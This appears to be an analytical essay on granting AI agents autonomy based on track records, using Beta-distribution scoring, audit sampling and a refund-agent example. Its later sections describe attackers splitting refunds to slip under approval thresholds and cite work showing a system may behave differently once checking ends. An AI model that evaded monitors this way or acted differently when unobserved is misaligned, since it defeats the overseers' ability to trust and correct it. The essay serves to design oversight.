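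In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) look beyond success with twelve metrics, including whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether rewording the request makes it perform worse, and how serious its violations are. They leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well. They suggest that organizations set minimum scores before moving an agent from a pilot to real use, with stricter requirements for agents that act autonomously.

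One of their tests simulated airline customer service, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all 15 models. The researchers dropped 24 of the original 50 tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answer keys. The basic test ran the remaining 26 tasks five times each. If a model made no serious error in those 130 runs, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 2.3%, so a benchmark of this size can expose a bad agent but cannot show that serious errors are rare.

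Companies more often measure an agent's performance at work, usually by counting how often people correct it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), Weber and Taneja, who also criticized the ten-approval habit, track the share of outputs that need correction, separately for each skill. An agent advances only if that share is low and has fallen over time, and a person signs off. Taken literally, the rule would hold back an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate could not fall.

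The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) names its levels for AI agents after job titles, from "Intern" to "Principal". To be promoted, an agent needs at least two, four and then eight weeks at successive levels, accuracy above 95% and later 99%, and no critical incidents. At the third level it may issue refunds "within limits". The framework sets no minimum number of actions, so a nearly idle agent could be promoted as quickly as a busy one.

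*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a system that scores an agent from 0 to 100 on accuracy, safety and three other measures over its last 50 actions. Safety makes up a fifth of the score, so an agent with full marks elsewhere could reach the 96 points needed for full access with a safety score of only 80. AWS therefore adds a separate minimum for safety. But 50 actions is a very small sample. An agent that does something unsafe once in 100 actions on average has a 61% chance of doing nothing unsafe in 50.

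Schachter's *Earned Autonomy* describes a system he built to help run a game studio. An agent gets less credit for an approval if the user edited its draft, and none if the user changed more than 40% of it. Before he added this rule, agents were earning the right to act alone on work that users approved but had rewritten.

| Scheme | What it counts | What it grants | What withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
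| Feng and colleagues | Results of outside tests | A maximum level of autonomy | A change of model, tools or setting |
| Weber and Taneja | Corrections, for each skill | Drafting, then acting alone | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar inputs |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Weeks, accuracy and incidents | Four levels, from read-only to autonomous | Any significant incident |
| AWS | A score over 50 actions | Four levels, from read-only to full access | A low safety score or a detected attack |
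| Schachter | Approvals, edits and rejections | Drafting, delayed action or immediate action | Rejections, heavy edits and disuse |

Counting corrections can mislead, because tired reviewers also make few of them. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend planting test cases to see whether reviewers are still paying attention. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Response time is useful because a reviewer who approves a complicated payment in two seconds has probably not read it.

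Most of the schemes grant permissions separately for each type of task. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent may assess potential customers alone but can only draft contract terms for a person to see. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on agents that repair computer networks, demotes an agent only for the type of incident it has been handling badly. This limits the damage from a wrongly granted permission, but it also leaves less evidence for judging each one. An agent with 30,000 actions spread evenly over 100 types has only 300 of each.

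The schemes also differ on who makes the case for loosening. *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system reports that people changed its handling of only 15 of 1,240 invoice problems, all in minor ways, and offers to handle routine ones alone. Finding no serious errors in 1,240 cases would rule out error rates above about 1 in 410, which may or may not be low enough. It would be safer for someone other than the system to compile the figures. *The Agentic Company OS* does not let agents edit their own trust levels.

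### Scoring a record with a Beta distribution

Several schemes turn an agent's record into a score with a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. It has two parameters. Someone with no initial view starts at Beta(1,1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Each success then adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. The average of the distribution is

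first number ÷ (first number + second number)

Eight successes and no failures give Beta(9,1), with an average of 0.90. Eighty-nine successes and nine failures give Beta(90,10), which has the same average but much less uncertainty.

| Successes | Failures | Distribution | Average | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Beta(9,1) | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 89 | 9 | Beta(90,10) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 899 | 99 | Beta(900,100) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

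A gate should use the 5th percentile instead of the average because it is a cautious estimate. Given the starting assumption, there is a 95% chance that the true success rate is higher. All three agents would pass a gate that requires an average of 0.90, but the first, which has barely been tried, would fail one that requires a 5th percentile of 0.80.

Some proposals use the average anyway. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) promotes an agent if its average over the last 100 operations exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. Starting from Beta(1,1), an agent with one failure in 100 would narrowly pass, although its true failure rate could be as high as 4.6%. Schachter measures uncertainty separately and requires it to be low, but twelve unedited approvals would meet both of his thresholds for acting alone, even though the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. He also tests what is at stake in each action.

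Designers often adjust the counts, which changes what the score means. Schachter counts a rejection as two failures. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) gives an example in which failures count triple, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at a score of 0.75. Weighting failures more heavily is a reasonable way to make trust fall quickly, but the resulting score is not the agent's success rate.

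The same paper multiplies the old counts by a forgetting factor at each step so that recent behavior matters more. With a factor of 0.99, the record never contains more than about 100 actions' worth of evidence, so even an agent that has never failed cannot be shown to have a failure rate below about 3%. To keep 30,000 actions' worth, the factor would have to be about 0.99997, and the score would then be slow to reflect a decline.

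A single score also treats all failures alike. Pan and colleagues point out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so serious errors need to be counted separately. Combining risk and reliability in one formula can hide the same problem, because higher trust can offset higher risk. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), the score is half the agent's trust plus 0.3 times its stability minus 0.2 times the risk, each on a scale from 0 to 1. These weights are design choices rather than measurements. Raising the risk from 0 to 1 would lower the score by 0.2 points, and raising the agent's trust from 0.6 to 1 would cancel that out.

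### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to decide refunds of up to $5,000 and will tolerate one serious error in 10,000 decisions, such an error being a payment to the wrong person or a large payment that nobody is owed. By the rule of three, the retailer needs about 30,000 checked refunds without a serious error. A Beta score gives the same answer, because 30,000 successes produce Beta(30,001, 1), whose 5th percentile is 0.9999. One serious error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 checked refunds.

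Checking a refund means comparing the agent's decision with the order and payment records. At two minutes each, 30,000 checks would take 1,000 hours. The count has to include every refund the agent proposes, not just the approved ones.

The retailer can reduce the work by limiting the loss from each error. If every serious error costs the full $5,000 and one occurs in 10,000 refunds, the average loss is 50 cents per refund. Suppose the retailer treats that as its budget. It can then tolerate an error rate of the budget divided by the largest loss, and the rule of three gives

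checked refunds needed ≈ 3 × largest loss ÷ budget per refund

Lowering the cap to $500 reduces the requirement to 3,000. Delaying each payment for two days would let the retailer cancel some mistaken payments. If the delay recovered 80% of the money, a $500 mistake would lose $100 on average, and the requirement would fall to 600.

| Arrangement | Largest loss from one error | Tolerated error rate | Checked refunds needed | Average loss before a 10% sample finds an error |
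|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $5,000 | $5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $45,000 |
| Refunds up to $500 | $500 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $4,500 |
| Refunds up to $500, with 80% recovered | $100 | 1 in 200 | 600 | $900 |

The smaller requirements permit more errors. At 1,000 refunds a day, an error rate of 1 in 200 means five serious errors daily. A retailer that objects to the errors themselves, perhaps because they expose customers' private details, would keep the limit of 1 in 10,000. The cap and the delay would reduce its losses, but it would still have to check 30,000 refunds.

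An agent's record on small refunds is weak evidence of how well it will handle large ones, which may involve business accounts or complicated orders. Staff can keep approving refunds above the cap and log what the agent proposed for each one, which builds a separate record for deciding later whether to raise the cap.

The last column of the table shows the effect of an audit sample. Once the agent acts alone, staff check a random tenth of its refunds, so, as in the factory plan, an average of nine serious errors go through before staff find one. At 1,000 refunds a day, if the error rate rose to 1 in 1,000, staff would take about ten days to find an error. The audit also adds to the record, though slowly. Increasing it from 3,000 checked refunds to 30,000 would take another 270,000 refunds.

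Staff could check more of the large refunds and fewer of the small ones, as long as they know each refund's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Or they could have another AI model do the checking. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an AI judge's error rate can depend on which agent it is judging. People would therefore have to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts for each agent.

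### Repeated attempts and yearly totals

In Taneja and Weber's scheme, a rejection resets the count of clean approvals to zero, but the agent can try again any number of times. The scheme requires 59 clean approvals in a row to rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to a single attempt, and an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed by luck. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent failing 5% of the time would need 392 approvals, on average, to reach 59 in a row.

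The refund agent would have the same opportunity. With a true error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, it would reach 30,000 clean refunds in a row after about 190,000 refunds in total, on average, or a little over six months at 1,000 a day. So the retailer should find and correct the cause of a serious error before starting a new count, and limit the number of attempts.

Luck also matters when an organization grants many permissions at once. If an agent had 100 types of permission and failed at exactly the tolerated rate in each, about five of those types would pass by chance on the first attempt.

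A low error rate per action can still produce many errors. Taneja and Weber give the example of a 0.5% failure rate, at which 1,000 unattended actions would almost certainly include at least one failure. At 1,000 refunds a day, a serious error rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 37 serious errors a year, which could cost over $180,000 without a lower cap. A retailer should probably first decide how much it can afford to lose in a year, then calculate the tolerated error rate from that.

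### Whether the record carries over to a new model

Just as the FAA approves each combination of airplane and engine, Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate whenever an agent's model, tools or setting changes, with a quicker review for minor changes. AWS reruns its tests whenever the instructions, configuration or tools change, and blocks the new version if it makes one unauthorized tool call in a simulated attack. A model provider could also update the model without any change by the customer, who would need some way to find out.

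A newer model isn't necessarily more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and does not always use the same one.

Schachter describes one agent whose emails became noticeably worse after a provider updated its model. Within two weeks, its score had fallen so far that it could no longer send emails without approval. He attributes the drop to the gradual discounting of old evidence. But this rule applies only to types of task that have gone unused for a week, so rejections and edits probably caused most of the drop. Two weeks may be fine for emails, but a refund agent could make 14,000 decisions in that time. He now also raises the uncertainty in an agent's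 score whenever its model changes.

Testing the new version statistically can require many cases. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent must pass at least 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the lower bound on its pass rate is 78.9%, so the result is inconclusive. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would accept an update only if the lower bound shows a worthwhile improvement on some measure and no more than a small decline on the protected ones. For errors as rare as 1 in 10,000, this would take tens of thousands of cases for each update. A retailer with 1,000 refunds a day would need a month to build each record, so if its model changed monthly, each version would be out of date by the time its record was complete.

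Agents have an advantage over engines and drivers here because the retailer can replay its logs. It can give the new model all 30,000 old cases and compare the model's decisions with the ones that staff checked. If the two agree on 29,700, staff only have to examine the other 300, which takes ten hours instead of 1,000.

Replay works less well for conversations, since a customer might have answered a different question differently. It also can't test a tool that didn't exist when the old cases occurred. The new model may not give the same answer twice, either. Rabanser and colleagues found inconsistent results even when they turned off the setting that adds randomness. Running each old case several times would help, and costs little compared with human checking.

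Agents can also build up new experience quickly. A retailer with 10,000 refunds a day would have 30,000 in three days, but those days might not include a holiday rush or a new discount, and a customer may take weeks to notice a missing payment. A minimum period is therefore useful as well as a minimum count, and it should be long enough for complaints to arrive.

### Shared flaws and hostile customers

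If 1,000 copies of an agent each handle 30 refunds, the retailer gets evidence about the agent's usual errors from 30,000 refunds. But the copies share any flaw that those refunds did not trigger. If the agent misreads a new type of gift card, every copy may start overpaying on the same day. A $500 cap on each refund would still allow a loss of $500,000 over 1,000 refunds, so the retailer also needs a limit on the daily total.

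A shared flaw also weakens the common safeguard of having one AI agent check another, much as a shared cause can stop both engines of an airplane. If each agent is wrong in 1% of cases, both will be wrong in 1 case in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but in 1 case in 100 if they always make them on the same cases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about tests of dangerous tasks. A hidden condition can make an agent succeed at every step on the same occasion, even when separate tests of each step suggest this would almost never happen.

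A record built on honest customers gives little idea of how the agent will respond to customers who want money they are not owed, because those customers choose what the agent sees. If a trick works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who can automate 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and can then repeat whatever worked.

Attackers can also disguise an action so that it falls below the approval threshold. Taneja and Weber tested their own gate, which sorts commands by how dangerous they are, on 59 commands that had been rewritten without changing their effects. It recognized 75% of them, but none of the three that spread one dangerous action over several commands. An attacker could similarly split a $3,000 refund claim into six of $500. Limiting each customer's total refunds would stop this more reliably than a better record would.

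Singh (2026) showed in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a clean record cannot rule out a system that behaves differently once checking ends. Continued monitoring can limit the harm if someone is able to revoke the permission. The retailer should therefore keep auditing a sample of refunds for as long as the agent runs, and choose the sample after each decision so that the agent gets no signal of which refunds staff will check.

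### Irreversible actions

Under many of the proposals, agents cannot earn permission for certain actions, however good their record. In *The Agentic Company OS*, legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold always need a person. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permission only for routine tasks that are easy to reverse.

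Under the refund formula, if one mistake could cost $5 million and the budget were still 50 cents per action, the agent would need 30 million checked actions without a serious error, which would take 82 years at 1,000 a day. Some losses, such as a death or the destruction of a company's only copy of its records, do not fit into a budget per action at all. People also learn from errors they can see. Users in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake, but if an action is irreversible, that caution may come too late to prevent a disaster.

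The main reply is that human approval may add very little safety. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, more than six in seven still get through. A good record can itself make reviewers careless. IMDA warned, according to Computer Weekly, that people tend to trust an automated system too much when it has worked well in the past. IDC expects that within two to three years there will be too much AI output for people to review it all, and IMDA also considers constant oversight impractical at scale.

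This is a good argument against asking people to approve everything, but a much weaker one for letting agents take irreversible actions alone. Loosening the threshold for reversible actions would remove most of the harmless requests that tire reviewers, so they might check the rest more carefully. The retailer could test this by planting a few bad requests among the rest. If staff still missed most of them, the retailer would need a stronger safeguard, such as a second reviewer or a ban on the action, despite the agent's good record.

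A company can often avoid the choice by making the action reversible. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* gives the example of an agent that removes fraudulent emails from employees' mailboxes. The agent can safely read every message, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate one. If the agent instead moved suspicious messages to a folder for 30 days, employees could recover any removed by mistake, and the company could let the agent act alone with a much shorter record. Only the final deletion would still need a person's approval, and one person could approve a month's messages after checking a random sample.
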